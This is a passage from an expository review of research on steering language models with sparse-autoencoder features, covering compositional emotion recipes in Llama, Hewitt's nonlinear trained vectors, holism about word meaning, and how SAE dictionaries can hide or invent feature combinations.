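The early searches found no working feature in Llama for surprise, joy or adoration. A further search by vocabulary projection found a feature for surprise that got eight of ten votes. For joy and adoration, Presa and Oliveira searched among the top 30 candidates and marked down those that leaned toward a neighbouring emotion, such as excitement for joy or romance for adoration. None of the features they steered with got more than two of ten votes at any strength they tried. One promising feature for joy got no votes at a coefficient of 8, and at 12 it produced scenes that the judges called nostalgic. The study did find single features that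 passed for each of these two emotions under other judging rules, so the failure is specific to this test.

Presa and Oliveira then tried five combinations for each emotion. They chose the features by literary intuition, thinking of joy as uplift plus reverence, and of adoration as love plus reverence in a physical, concrete style. Both use the reverent-grateful feature, one of eleven that give Llama different first-person voices when it answers questions about itself. A typical phrase in this voice is "a small grace; the morning came". For each combination, the model wrote three scenes and the five judges cast 15 votes.

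| Features added in Llama (coefficients) | Votes for joy | Votes for adoration |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement (8) + reverent-grateful (4.5) | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Romance (10) + reverent-grateful (6) | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Romance (10) + reverent-grateful (6) + show-don't-tell (5) | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

These are the two successful combinations and one partial version of the combination for adoration. Presa and Oliveira don't list the other combinations they tried, so readers can't tell whether those had the wrong features or just the wrong strengths.

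The joy result is the clearer of the two. Steering with the excitement feature alone, at the same coefficient, produced excitement, and the reverent-grateful feature alone produced a reverent tone. Neither passed the yes/no test for joy. The combination still received all 15 votes when Presa and Oliveira raised the coefficients to 10 and 5, and then to 12 and 6, so it is unlikely that joy appeared by accident at one particular strength. However, the ratio between the two features hardly changed in these runs, so they don't show how much of each feature joy requires.

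The vote count for each feature alone is missing. A feature that got no votes for joy and one that got six of 15 would both have failed the test, but the second result would make joy look much less like a product of the combination. It would mean that excitement alone already produces some joy and that reverence adds more.

The adoration result is weaker than it first appears, because romance and reverence together already got 12 of 15 votes for adoration. Adding the show-don't-tell feature left that number unchanged and reduced the votes for joy from eight to three. (The judges answered a separate question about each emotion, so the two numbers can add up to more than 15.) Presa and Oliveira call the added feature critical, which is true for telling adoration apart from joy but not for producing adoration. Romance is also close in meaning to adoration, so it would help to know how many votes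 the romance feature alone got for adoration.

The samples are also small, with only three scenes for each combination. Five judges read each scene, so the fifteen votes are not fifteen independent tests. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, by the usual 95% standard. Counting the scenes at the two higher strengths as well gives joy nine successes out of nine and raises this lower limit to about 72%. The joy recipe therefore probably works most of the time for the kind of scene that Presa and Oliveira used, but there is no comparable evidence for adoration.

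They also paired the reverent-grateful feature with sadness, horror, fear, awe and anger to check whether it changes other emotions in a similar way, and had judges classify the tone of the scenes. Only fear clearly became more contemplative. Scenes of sadness and awe were contemplative already, and anger and horror stayed as raw as before. Presa and Oliveira therefore don't claim that reverence is a general ingredient of emotions. This limit is useful, but it makes the theory harder to use, because nothing in the theory predicts that reverence should transform excitement but not anger.

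In Gemma, a single feature got 10 of 12 votes for joy and was also the best candidate for adoration, with six of 12. Presa and Oliveira suggest that it represents a broader, pleasant feeling with some reverence in it, which appears as joy or adoration depending on the context and the strength. That description closely matches the sum of the two features in Llama's joy recipe. Presa and Oliveira leave open whether the two models have found different solutions to the same problem.

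### Styles

Presa and Oliveira looked for styles in the same two models. Their main example is "show, don't tell", the advice to convey an emotion through actions and physical details without naming it. They wrote 60 prompts and had each model respond to each under three instructions: to write freely, to avoid clichés, and to show and not tell. In each model, one feature stood out as much more active under the last instruction than when the model wrote freely. Neither feature was prominent when the models only avoided clichés, so neither seems to be a feature for careful writing in general.

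Steering with this feature changed the style without any instruction. In one prompt, a couple breaks up over dinner. Gemma's steered version opens with the clink of silverware, the hiss of a steamer and the murmur of other tables, and it names no emotion. The Llama example is less convincing. It adds physical detail to the unsteered version, but it also includes a "melancholy veil" and hearts that weigh heavily, the kind of telling the feature is supposed to remove. Presa and Oliveira illustrate the change with passages like these but report no judge votes for it, so the evidence is weaker than for most of the emotions.

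The effect in Llama grew as the coefficient rose from 2.5 to 6, as one would expect if the direction controls the degree of a style. At 7.5, the prose turned into something like an academic paper with citations. The feature's effect also depends on the prompt. When the prompt is about Llama's inner experience, the same feature at the same strength produces a first-person voice full of images of the body. So one feature can have two quite different effects, and it isn't obvious which it contributes to the adoration recipe.

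Results were mixed for two other styles. Defamiliarization, which the critic Viktor Shklovsky described in 1917, presents familiar things as if they were strange. Free indirect discourse presents a character's thoughts without a phrase such as "she thought". For each style, Presa and Oliveira wrote 12 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair had the same content, but only one used the technique. They found a single Llama feature for defamiliarization. The feature scored 7 out of 10 in a test for confusion with free indirect discourse.

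They found no single feature for free indirect discourse, and the candidates produced defamiliarization instead. They suspect that the style depends on structure. It works partly by leaving words out, which a feature that promotes certain words might never capture. They also report no combination of features that produces it. So far it resembles joy only in that the search for a single feature failed, which is not enough to class it as a joint effect.

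Presa and Oliveira also report that a lyrical first-person voice in Llama arises from two features together. They steered with both features while the model answered five questions about itself, five times each. One of the 25 answers described a first-person experience with no disclaimer about being an AI. Nine met a looser criterion, which accepted lyrical or autobiographical content even after a disclaimer. Steering with either feature alone did not remove the disclaimer.

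One success in 25 is not enough to establish a joint-only effect. If one of the features alone had the same 4% success rate, it would still produce no successes in 25 answers about 36% of the time. The nine softer successes are stronger evidence, but one of the two features already made the model's self-descriptions more lyrical when steered alone. The pair may only increase that feature's existing effect.

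### Needing more features for strength

Other researchers have found that some emotions involve more features than others, but this does not necessarily support Presa and Oliveira. The clearest case comes from synthetic speech. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied IndexTTS2, a model in which a transformer turns text into a sequence of speech tokens and another component then produces the sound. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the transformer's activity while the model generated 56,000 utterances in seven emotions.

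To find the features for an emotion, they compared utterances with the same words and the same speaker, one emotional and one neutral. For each feature, they calculated

$$\Delta_i = r_i^{\text{emotion}} - r_i^{\text{neutral}},$$

where $r_i$ is the share of utterances in which feature $i$ is active at least once. The top six features for anger all scored 1, which means that they were active in every angry utterance and in no neutral one. The top six for happiness, anger and sadness had no features in common.

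Du and colleagues then steered neutral speech with the top one, three or six features for each emotion. They used a separate model that represents the emotional content of speech to measure how close the result came to real recordings of that emotion. One feature was enough to move speech steadily toward happiness. Using three or six features helped more for anger and sadness.

This is not enough for the joint-only view, which requires that no feature push speech toward anger when steered alone. Purely additive effects can look joint-only if speech sounds angry only past a certain threshold, as with the pass mark in the invented joy ratings. Each feature alone may push speech toward anger, but not far enough to reach that threshold.

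If the features contribute equally and their effects add, tripling the strength of one should work as well as adding two more. In practice it might not, because steering strongly in one direction can ruin the output before the emotion appears. Spreading the steering over several features may avoid this problem. That is a good practical reason to combine features, but it doesn't mean that anger is made up of other things.

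Some of the advantage of six features over one could also come from steering harder, with a longer vector. Du and colleagues add the same amount to every selected feature, and all the decoder directions in their SAE have length one. If those directions are roughly at right angles, the vector for six features is about $\sqrt{6}$ times as long as the vector for one, or about 2.4 times.

Their comparison with other vectors also makes it hard to say that emotional speech requires separate features. They tested the usual vector, which is the average difference between emotional and neutral activity, and a sum of six random features. The scores measure similarity to the target emotion, and the last column gives 20 listeners' average rating, from 0 to 5, of how accurately the speech conveyed it.

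| Steering vector | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
| Averaged difference | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |

The selected features did only slightly better than the averaged vector. Listeners found the random features far less accurate, although their similarity scores for anger and sadness were surprisingly close to the others. Small differences in the similarity score, including those between one feature and six, may therefore not mean much.

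Du and colleagues argue that emotional speech combines several acoustic changes and that each feature produces some of them. Steering with one feature raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder, but had no clear effect on the duration of the speech. Their account is sensible, and it is compositional in the sense that the features' effects add up to the emotional speech. The number of parts is less certain, because the emotions split into more pieces when they trained a larger SAE with 10,240 features.

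### Features for recognizing emotions

Shu, Singh and ElSherief studied how models recognize emotions in text, so their results are less direct evidence about steering. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), they gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 short descriptions of events, written by people who had reported what they felt, and had the models name the emotion from a list of six. At every layer, they set candidate SAE features to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for each emotion word.

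Some features affected all six scores about equally. To set these aside, the researchers turned the size of each feature's effect on each emotion, $|w_e|$, into a proportion and calculated the normalized entropy:

$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_e p_e \log p_e.$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 for a feature that affects one emotion and 1 for a feature that affects all six equally. The method keeps the features with low entropy, then reduces each emotion's set to the fewest features that have nearly the full effect when removed together.

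On average, this left 3.3 features per layer for each emotion, and 251 different features per model. The small number per layer is the better guide to how many features a model uses at once. Much of the larger number comes from counting again at every layer, and the layers pass information along. When Shu and colleagues removed the fear features at one layer but restored those at the next layer that had any, they recovered between 73% and 105% of the lost score.

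The differences between emotions resemble those in the speech results. Disgust has about twice as many features as fear, but each has about a quarter of the effect of a fear feature. Multiplying the activity of the disgust features by eight raised the models' F1 score for recognizing disgust (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from about 0.4 to 0.6. Here, too, an emotion with weak features benefits from stronger amplification. Joy is in the middle, with more features than fear and weaker ones, but it doesn't stand out from the other emotions as it does in Presa and Oliveira's study of Llama.

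When a model has several features for one emotion, they might be alternatives, each responding to a different kind of situation. In some of the models, Shu and colleagues found that one group of joy features is more active for time spent with other people and another for achievements and rewards. Disgust sometimes divides into physical disgust and moral disapproval. A model with one feature for the joy of company and another for the joy of success doesn't need both to represent joy.

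In their closest test to steering, they copied the activity of a whole set of features from a text about one emotion into a text about another. The fear features often changed the model's answer to fear, while the disgust features frequently changed it to anger. Because they copied each layer's set as a whole, the test can't show whether one feature would have been enough, whether the effects of several added up, or whether the change required a particular combination.

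Joy in Llama remains the best candidate in these studies for an emotion that arises only from features together, because the excitement feature alone seems to produce a different emotion rather than faint joy. To rule out the additive explanation, we would need to know how joyful the excitement scenes were on a graded scale, and whether steering more strongly with either feature alone ever produced joy. Presa and Oliveira report each feature's separate effect only at the strength used in the combination, and only as a pass or fail.

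## The view that directions have no fixed meaning when added

Both views described so far assume that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes or another vector is added to it. Hewitt used common language models and steering goals to build steering vectors for which this assumption is false.

### Hewitt's two experiments

Hewitt trains the steering vector directly instead of averaging examples or taking features from a dictionary. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the vector until adding it makes the model likely to write the wanted responses. One of the four tasks is negative sentiment. Each training example pairs a request, such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, with a chosen response. An LLM judge then decides whether the steered model's responses are negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in related work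 but replaced it because the examples were already rather positive.

The training objective combines likelihood with a penalty called KL regularization. For one task $i$, an objective of this kind can be written as

$$L_i(u) = -\log p_u(y \mid x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p_0),$$

averaged over the examples. Here $u$ is the vector added, $x$ the request, $y$ the chosen response, $p_u$ the steered model and $p_0$ the original one. The first term is small when the steered model finds the chosen response likely. The second measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, which discourages vectors that ruin the prose, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

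The first experiment produced a single vector $v_1$ and four coefficients. Adding $\alpha_i v_1$ steers the model for task $i$ alone. In the notation above, $L_i(\alpha_i v_1)$ has to be low for all four tasks. Under Olah's second tenet, the four coefficients should have produced four intensities of one quality.

In the second experiment, $v_1$ steers the model toward one task and $v_2$ toward another, but $v_1 + v_2$ steers it toward an unrelated third task. If Olah's first tenet held, the model would do both of the original tasks.

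### How strength can change the effect

It is easy to think that the residual stream rules this out, since every layer only adds to it. Hewitt argues against this in another note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Suppose that $c_j$ is what layer $j$ normally adds and $c_j'$ is what it adds after someone has steered the model with $v$ at layer $q$. At a later layer $\ell$, the stream is

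$$h'^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + v + \sum_{j=q+1}^{\ell}(c_j' - c_j).$$

The vector $v$ stays unchanged, but the last term contains every later layer's response to it, and those responses aren't linear in $v$. The note also points out that one can write the activity of any network as a sum of its layers' contributions in this way, even one without a residual stream, so the sum doesn't guarantee anything about steering.

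A small invented example shows how a change in strength could change the behaviour altogether. Let $s$ be how far the stream points in some direction, and suppose that a perceptron computes

$$r(s) = \max(0, s-1) - 2\max(0, s-2) + \max(0, s-3).$$

This function is zero until $s$ reaches 1, rises to 1 at $s = 2$, and is zero again from $s = 3$ onward. Three units are enough to build it, and three more could respond only around $s = 4$. A vector whose coefficient determines whether it raises $s$ to 2, 4, 6 or 8 could then trigger four separate behaviours, none of which is a stronger version of another.

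Under the same arrangement, adding two vectors can replace the behaviour each produces alone with a different one. If each vector raises $s$ by 2, their sum raises it by 4, which switches off the response at 2 and switches on the one at 4. A sum is also often longer than either vector, so a new behaviour might come from the extra length, the new direction or both. Steering with the sum scaled back to the original length would help separate these explanations.

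Hewitt accepts that additive steering often works and suggests that residual connections may make it easier to learn functions that respond well to addition. If so, training would tend to produce such functions, but researchers would still have to check each case.

### What this means for joy

Suppose a researcher tested Hewitt's $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the third task with the two-by-two design, without knowing how Hewitt made the vectors. The model would perform the third task only when both vectors were added, which is a clear joint-only effect. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the third task is composed of the first two. The two-by-two design can therefore show that a behaviour needs both vectors, but not that the behaviour combines the vectors' meanings.

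Presa and Oliveira predicted from the meanings of the excitement and reverence features that combining them would produce joy, which is some evidence that the meanings matter. The combination also worked at higher strengths, as one would expect if the features kept their meanings over that range.

Other features in the same study were less stable, such as the candidate for joy that produced nostalgia at a higher strength. Although nobody trained these features to change with strength, they are much weaker evidence than Hewitt's vectors. Strong steering can damage text in many ways, and a damaged scene may happen to look nostalgic, whereas Hewitt's vector steers selectively for a task at each strength.

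### Whether trained vectors are natural

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent tuned the thousands of numbers in each vector to produce exactly these odd effects. Nobody selects SAE features or averaged vectors for what they do at other strengths or when summed, so they may not have these effects.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call the other vectors more natural, since an average of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also a strange object and it isn't clear what should count as a basic feature. Hewitt adds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averaged ones, with less harm to quality and fewer unwanted effects, citing work by Cao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition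 avoids the counterexamples, and allows that such a definition may exist.

Some researchers view averages more favorably. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean of the differences is the optimal vector for steering negative examples toward positive ones. It compares the mean with two alternatives, the main direction of variation among the differences and the parameters of a classifier. Hewitt's vectors are trained on the text that the steered model writes, but neither alternative is, so the proof doesn't contradict the claim that trained vectors work better.

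How well a vector steers a model does not show whether its direction is natural to the model. A vector trained on the model's output can exploit anything in the later layers that produces the right text, even if the model never uses that direction itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate: that one can read task information out of the residual stream with the model's own output vectors, and that one can induce the task by adding a vector. In its experiments on function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, adding a vector could induce a task even when the task could not be read out this way. A direction can therefore steer a behaviour well without being a readable representation of it.

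In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues use counterfactuals to define linear representation, once for output words and once for input sentences. They prove that the first definition connects to reading a concept out and the second to steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that, in the ideal case, concepts that don't interfere logically have directions at right angles under a suitable measure, and steering one doesn't change the others. But this can't hold for every concept if there are more independent concepts than dimensions.

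A definition of this kind might exclude Hewitt's vectors, but it could be circular. If "natural" means that a vector has the same effect at every strength and in every sum, then natural vectors obey Olah's tenets by definition. A useful definition would identify natural vectors by some other property, so that experiments could test whether they obey the tenets.

One such property is that the model's activity on ordinary text moves along the direction, over the range of strengths used. SAE features have an advantage here, since the SAE learns them from the model's activity. Steering can lose this advantage, because a noticeable effect usually requires pushing a feature beyond the level it reaches on ordinary text.

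Another candidate is the individual neuron, which is part of the network regardless of which dictionary researchers train. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that most neurons in larger language models stand for one central concept. thezvi considers the work important but some reactions to it overblown. If the claim is right, the network has some natural units, but it remains open how those units behave together.

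There is also evidence that vectors a model develops in training can combine sensibly. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) steers a transformer to weighted mixtures of task vectors, one for each task it learned in training. The output followed the weights throughout the range. A baseline that gave only the output for the most heavily weighted task did well when one task had nearly all the weight and badly when the weights were balanced. The weights add up to one, though, so the result doesn't cover Hewitt's case, in which both vectors are added at full strength.

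Hewitt also mentions a natural counterexample from Csordás and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence, on a repetition task. The networks developed "onion-like" nonlinear representations of position on their own. These representations arose more naturally than Hewitt's own counterexample, but in networks quite unlike a modern language model.

### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

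How much Hewitt's vectors refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version is meant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, and a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Hewitt credits the distinction to Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

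Hewitt acknowledges that the experiments don't challenge the weak form. They don't strictly refute the strong form as defined here either, because every feature could be a direction even if most of the residual stream's infinitely many directions represent nothing. The experiments do show that "adding this vector produces negative sentiment" doesn't justify concluding "this direction means negative sentiment", at least without other evidence.

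One pair of vectors whose sum has an unrelated effect shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are. Among SAE features, they could be one pair in ten or one in a million. The only way to find out is to measure how ordinary features interact.

The literature can look divided because its claims address different questions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the view that concepts are approximately linear directions, while Hewitt tells researchers not to rely on it. The many cases in which a direction influences the output as expected establish the weak form of this view and make linearity a sensible first guess. Hewitt's advice concerns what to assume about an untested direction, particularly where safety depends on it. Success with other directions isn't enough to justify relying on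 linearity in that case. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes, steering often works even when a direction has only some of the ideal properties, so successful steering is also weak evidence that the direction has the others.

### Whether a word's meaning is made of features

The dispute has a philosophical counterpart about what a model represents when it reads a word, not what happens when someone steers it. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) gives the name "feature composition view" to the idea that a word's meaning in context is composed of the meanings of the SAE features active on it, and asks whether it is correct. On this view, "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model would remove ferocious and dangerous from "lion" and add cuddly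 and soft.

Features add up to the activity, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't show they are parts of the meaning. Suppose every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Some columns will be identical, and one could build many words from shared columns, but a column isn't part of any word's meaning. Unlike the columns, many features make sense to a human reader, and this is the real evidence that features are parts of the meaning.

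Grindrod tests the feature composition view on the word "growing", from a passage near the start of *Moby Dick* in which the narrator describes himself as "growing grim". The features come from an early SAE for a single-layer transformer. Grindrod picked the word because only four features contribute noticeably, which should make it an easy case for the view.

| What the feature responds to | Activation (% of maximum) |
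|---|---|
| Forms of the verb "grow" | 45.44 |
| First-person text and the passage of time | 15.02 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Verbs that involve parts of the body | 8.29 |

All four fit the passage, but the first already supplies the core meaning, and the other three describe the word's form and surroundings. Grindrod concludes that this is far from the decomposition philosophers had in mind, in which a word's meaning divides into simpler meanings, as "bachelor" might divide into "unmarried" and "man".

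The example is even less favourable than that, because none of the four features stands for "becoming", which is what "growing" means when a mouth grows grim. The first feature responds most strongly to literal increases in size or quantity. If the model represents the right sense at all, it does so through the combination or in something the four labels miss. A one-layer model may also fail to work out the sense, so the example is weak evidence about larger models.

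A list of features also leaves out how they relate to one another. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* argues that an account of feature vectors is incomplete unless it explains whether and how networks combine them to represent more complicated relationships. A sum has no order, so adding "first person", "body" and "grow" doesn't by itself specify whose body it is or what is happening to it.

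Grindrod also discusses an older objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" consists of colour plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning without colour, but whatever picks out red already picks out a colour. Features that come in degrees raise a second puzzle, because it is unclear what adding half the normal amount of royal would do to "king". This puzzle matters less for emotions, since people can be slightly or extremely excited. Olah's notes also allow for features that are only on or off, and the idea that scaling a feature changes its intensity might not apply to them.

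Grindrod rejects the feature composition view in favor of a form of holism, the idea that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. In a language model, the relation is similarity, which appears as closeness in the model's vector space. Features and words are then points in the same network of similarities, and features are no more basic than words. Grindrod acknowledges that this network might need infinitely many points, because there is always another direction between any two, but replies that most of these in-between directions probably mean nothing. For example, there is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

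Joy in Llama looks like an exception. The sum of the features in its recipe lies between the directions for excitement and reverence, and adding that sum makes the model write joyfully. If Presa and Oliveira are right, joy is made of these two features. A holist could accept the same results and say only that joy lies near both, just as Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille without being made of them.

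## Whether a missing single feature is a fact about the model or about the dictionary

In Llama, the recipe for joy adds up to the single vector

$$v = 8\,\hat d_1 + 4.5\,\hat d_2,$$

where $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ are the decoder directions for excitement and for the reverent-grateful voice, each scaled to length one. Nothing prevents a researcher from adding one more entry to the dictionary, $d^* = v/\lVert v\rVert$. Steering with that entry alone, at a coefficient of $\lVert v\rVert$, would have exactly the same effect as steering with the pair. The statement that no single feature produces joy is therefore always relative to a dictionary.

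The same algebra can turn a single feature into a combination. Suppose that one feature, with vector $u$, produces fear at full strength but not at half strength. For any other vector $w$,

$$u = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}u + w\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}u - w\right).$$

If $w$ is small, neither bracketed vector produces fear alone, but the two together do. So for any emotion that needs a minimum strength, some pair of vectors will produce it only together, even if the emotion has a feature of its own. This effect shows how an emotion is built only if there is an independent reason to treat the two vectors as units.

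Part of Presa and Oliveira's claim still holds. Adding $v$ makes Llama write joyful scenes, and adding either part at the same strength does not. That is a fact about Llama, whichever dictionary is used. The more interesting claim is that Llama represents excitement and reverence separately and produces joy by combining them, with no separate direction for joy. If so, both directions should be active when Llama writes joyfully without steering, and weakening either should make the writing less joyful. The evidence for the joy recipe comes from steering, which doesn't test these predictions.

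### Single features that turned up later

The study itself contains several emotions that seemed to lack a working feature until something about the search changed.

Presa and Oliveira at first concluded that Llama's training had blocked confusion. They had tested the feature that stood out most on scenes of confusion, and it scored zero out of seven across four strengths and three kinds of prompt. But that feature promotes words such as "street", "city" and "sidewalk", and steering with it produced scenes of people lost in a city. When they searched the whole dictionary by vocabulary, they found a feature that promotes "clarify", "misconception" and "confusion", and it produced confusion in three scenes out of three. They now describe the earlier result as a misidentification. The argument that joy has no single feature also starts from repeated failure, so it could have the same problem.

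Steering for craving and envy was too weak at first, and raising the coefficient fixed it. Presa and Oliveira therefore advise testing several strengths before giving up on a feature. Weak steering probably doesn't explain the failure to find a feature for joy, since the candidates failed the yes/no test at every strength they tried.

Adoration is the strongest counterexample. In the forced-choice test, where each judge picked one of the fifteen later emotions, a single Llama feature at a coefficient of 5.5 was enough for adoration. This is another of the features for first-person voices, and it produces autobiographical text about post-war Detroit and a car assembly line. Under the same rule, the three-feature recipe passed in only one scene out of three. Presa and Oliveira infer that some of these voices carry emotional content as well as a style, yet they still call adoration in Llama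 a compositional finding because it got 12 votes out of 15 on the yes/no test. That is hard to accept, because they regard forced choice as the more demanding test, and it let judges choose adoration's close neighbours joy, romance and admiration instead.

The original search could easily have missed this feature. For joy and adoration, the last vocabulary search considered only the top 30 of 131,072 features, and a feature for a voice from Detroit is unlikely to rank high for words about adoration. Disgust, which had only a partial match before, also passed the forced-choice test with an unlikely feature, the one that makes Llama talk like an institutional assistant. Failing to find a feature among plausible candidates is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary lacks one, and even weaker evidence that the model does.

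Presa and Oliveira also mention single features that pass for joy in Llama, both under forced choice and when judges are asked only whether a scene could plausibly evoke joy. They concede that the second result "tempers the strict-compositional claim". But both results are weaker evidence than the adoration result. The forced-choice list left out excitement, amusement and satisfaction, all from the original twelve, so a judge who read a merely excited scene would have had no better option than joy. The plausibility question has a similar problem, since an excited scene could also plausibly evoke joy.

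Finding a single feature for joy in Gemma but not in Llama doesn't prove that the models differ, because their dictionaries also differ. The dictionaries are different types of SAE, and they were trained on different kinds of model. The Llama SAE was trained on the base model, while the Gemma SAE was trained on a model that had already been through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. If instruction tuning gave Llama a new direction for joy, an SAE trained on the base model would have no feature for it.

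### How a dictionary can create or hide a combination

Even an exhaustive search of one dictionary would not show whether a feature is missing from the model or only from the dictionary, because an SAE's training objective affects which combinations get an entry. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as directions $x$ and $y$ of length one, at right angles, so that the activity for a blue square is $x + y$. An SAE with an entry for each needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2, while an SAE with an entry for blue squares, $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$, needs one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but if training penalizes the total activation, the combined entry gets a lower penalty. The Llama SAE has no such penalty but limits each token to 50 active features, and the combined entry counts as one of them instead of two.

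In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) checked whether this happens in practice. They built tiny networks with four known true features in two pairs, and each example contained one feature from each pair. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations. In one setting, only one of five SAEs found any of the true features. When the two features in an example varied independently in strength, the SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly.

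Anders and colleagues then let three quarters of the examples contain only one feature. More of the SAEs found the true features, but not reliably under any setting. This is surprising because the penalty for a lone $x$ is 1 with the true features and about 1.41 with the combined ones, which need two entries to represent it. Across all the examples, with features of equal strength, the average penalty is 1.25 for the true features and 1.41 for the combinations. So the penalty can't fully explain the result, and training may have settled on a worse solution.

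The example is also unusually favourable to combinations. Two pairs of features make four combinations, the same as the number of features. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 combinations from only 20 features, and each combination would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features in such cases.

This bias casts more doubt on the single features in the catalogue than on the joy recipe. If excitement and reverence often occurred together in Llama, training would have favored a single SAE entry for both. Gemma's single feature for joy could be such a merged entry. Finding it shows that the dictionary has an entry for joy, but Gemma might still produce joy by combining other features.

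Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found both missing and combined entries in SAEs for real language models. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they took features from larger SAEs and added them one at a time to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, which means that it had been missing something. Others duplicated what it already had and made its reconstructions worse. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half that size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Joy could be missing from the Llama dictionary in the same way, although that dictionary is much larger.

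To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features to reconstruct 49,152 directions, and it used about four for each. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into a sum that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model could pick the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts therefore carry information about the whole, but the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of the Einstein feature may be missing from the list.

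An SAE can also break up something that the model treats as a unit. In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how a feature for words that start with L can split into one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. The paper detects such splits by training a classifier limited to a fixed number of SAE features. For L, the classifier improves sharply when it can use two features instead of one, while for N the second feature hardly helps.

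If joy had split into several narrower features in Llama, each might cover only one kind of joy, such as joy in company or in success, and might produce scenes too specific for the judges to call joy in general. These features would be active on different texts, whereas excitement and reverence would have to be active on the same joyful text if they were ingredients of joy. It should therefore be fairly easy to tell the two cases apart.

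Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". The SAE can represent "short" with one active feature instead of two if the "short" feature also supplies the direction for the initial S. The S feature is then inactive on "short", though it should be active. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in SAEs that are wider or allow fewer active features.

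Something similar could have happened to joy. Excited texts are often joyful, so the decoder direction for excitement might already contain part of a direction for joy. Steering with it would then add both, and the reverent feature might only calm the scene enough for joy to become its main emotion. This explanation would fit the reported votes just as well as the idea that joy is composed of excitement and reverence.

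### Taking a steering vector apart

A more direct approach would start from a vector known to work. One could average Llama's activations on joyful stories, then run the resulting vector through the SAE's encoder to see which features make it up. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show why the result can be badly misleading. Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They built it from 340 pairs of contrasting prompts.

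An SAE's encoder is trained on ordinary model activations. A steering vector is usually much shorter than these, so the encoder's fixed term $b_{\text{enc}}$ can dominate the result. To demonstrate this, Mayne and colleagues also ran a vector of zeros through the encoder. A correct decomposition of that vector would contain no features.

| Feature number | Activation for corrigibility vector | Activation for zero vector |
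|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The features that supposedly make up the corrigibility steering vector are nearly the same as those the encoder produces for a vector of zeros. Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain some components that are present whatever the text, and the encoder's bias compensates for them. Feature 4888, for example, has a bias of about 86 because ordinary activations are strongly negative in its direction. Subtracting one activation from another to make the steering vector removes these shared components, and scaling the result doesn't restore them.

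The other problem is that a steering vector can contain a negative amount of a feature, but SAE activations cannot go below zero. Of the features active on either corrigible or uncorrigible prompts, 51.2% were more active on the uncorrigible ones. The vector should contain a negative amount of each, but the SAE cannot show this, so these features seem irrelevant. They can also make the wrong feature appear. Feature 14004 is active mainly on the uncorrigible prompts, and its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517, with a cosine of −0.82. The SAE therefore represents the decrease in 14004 as an increase in 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

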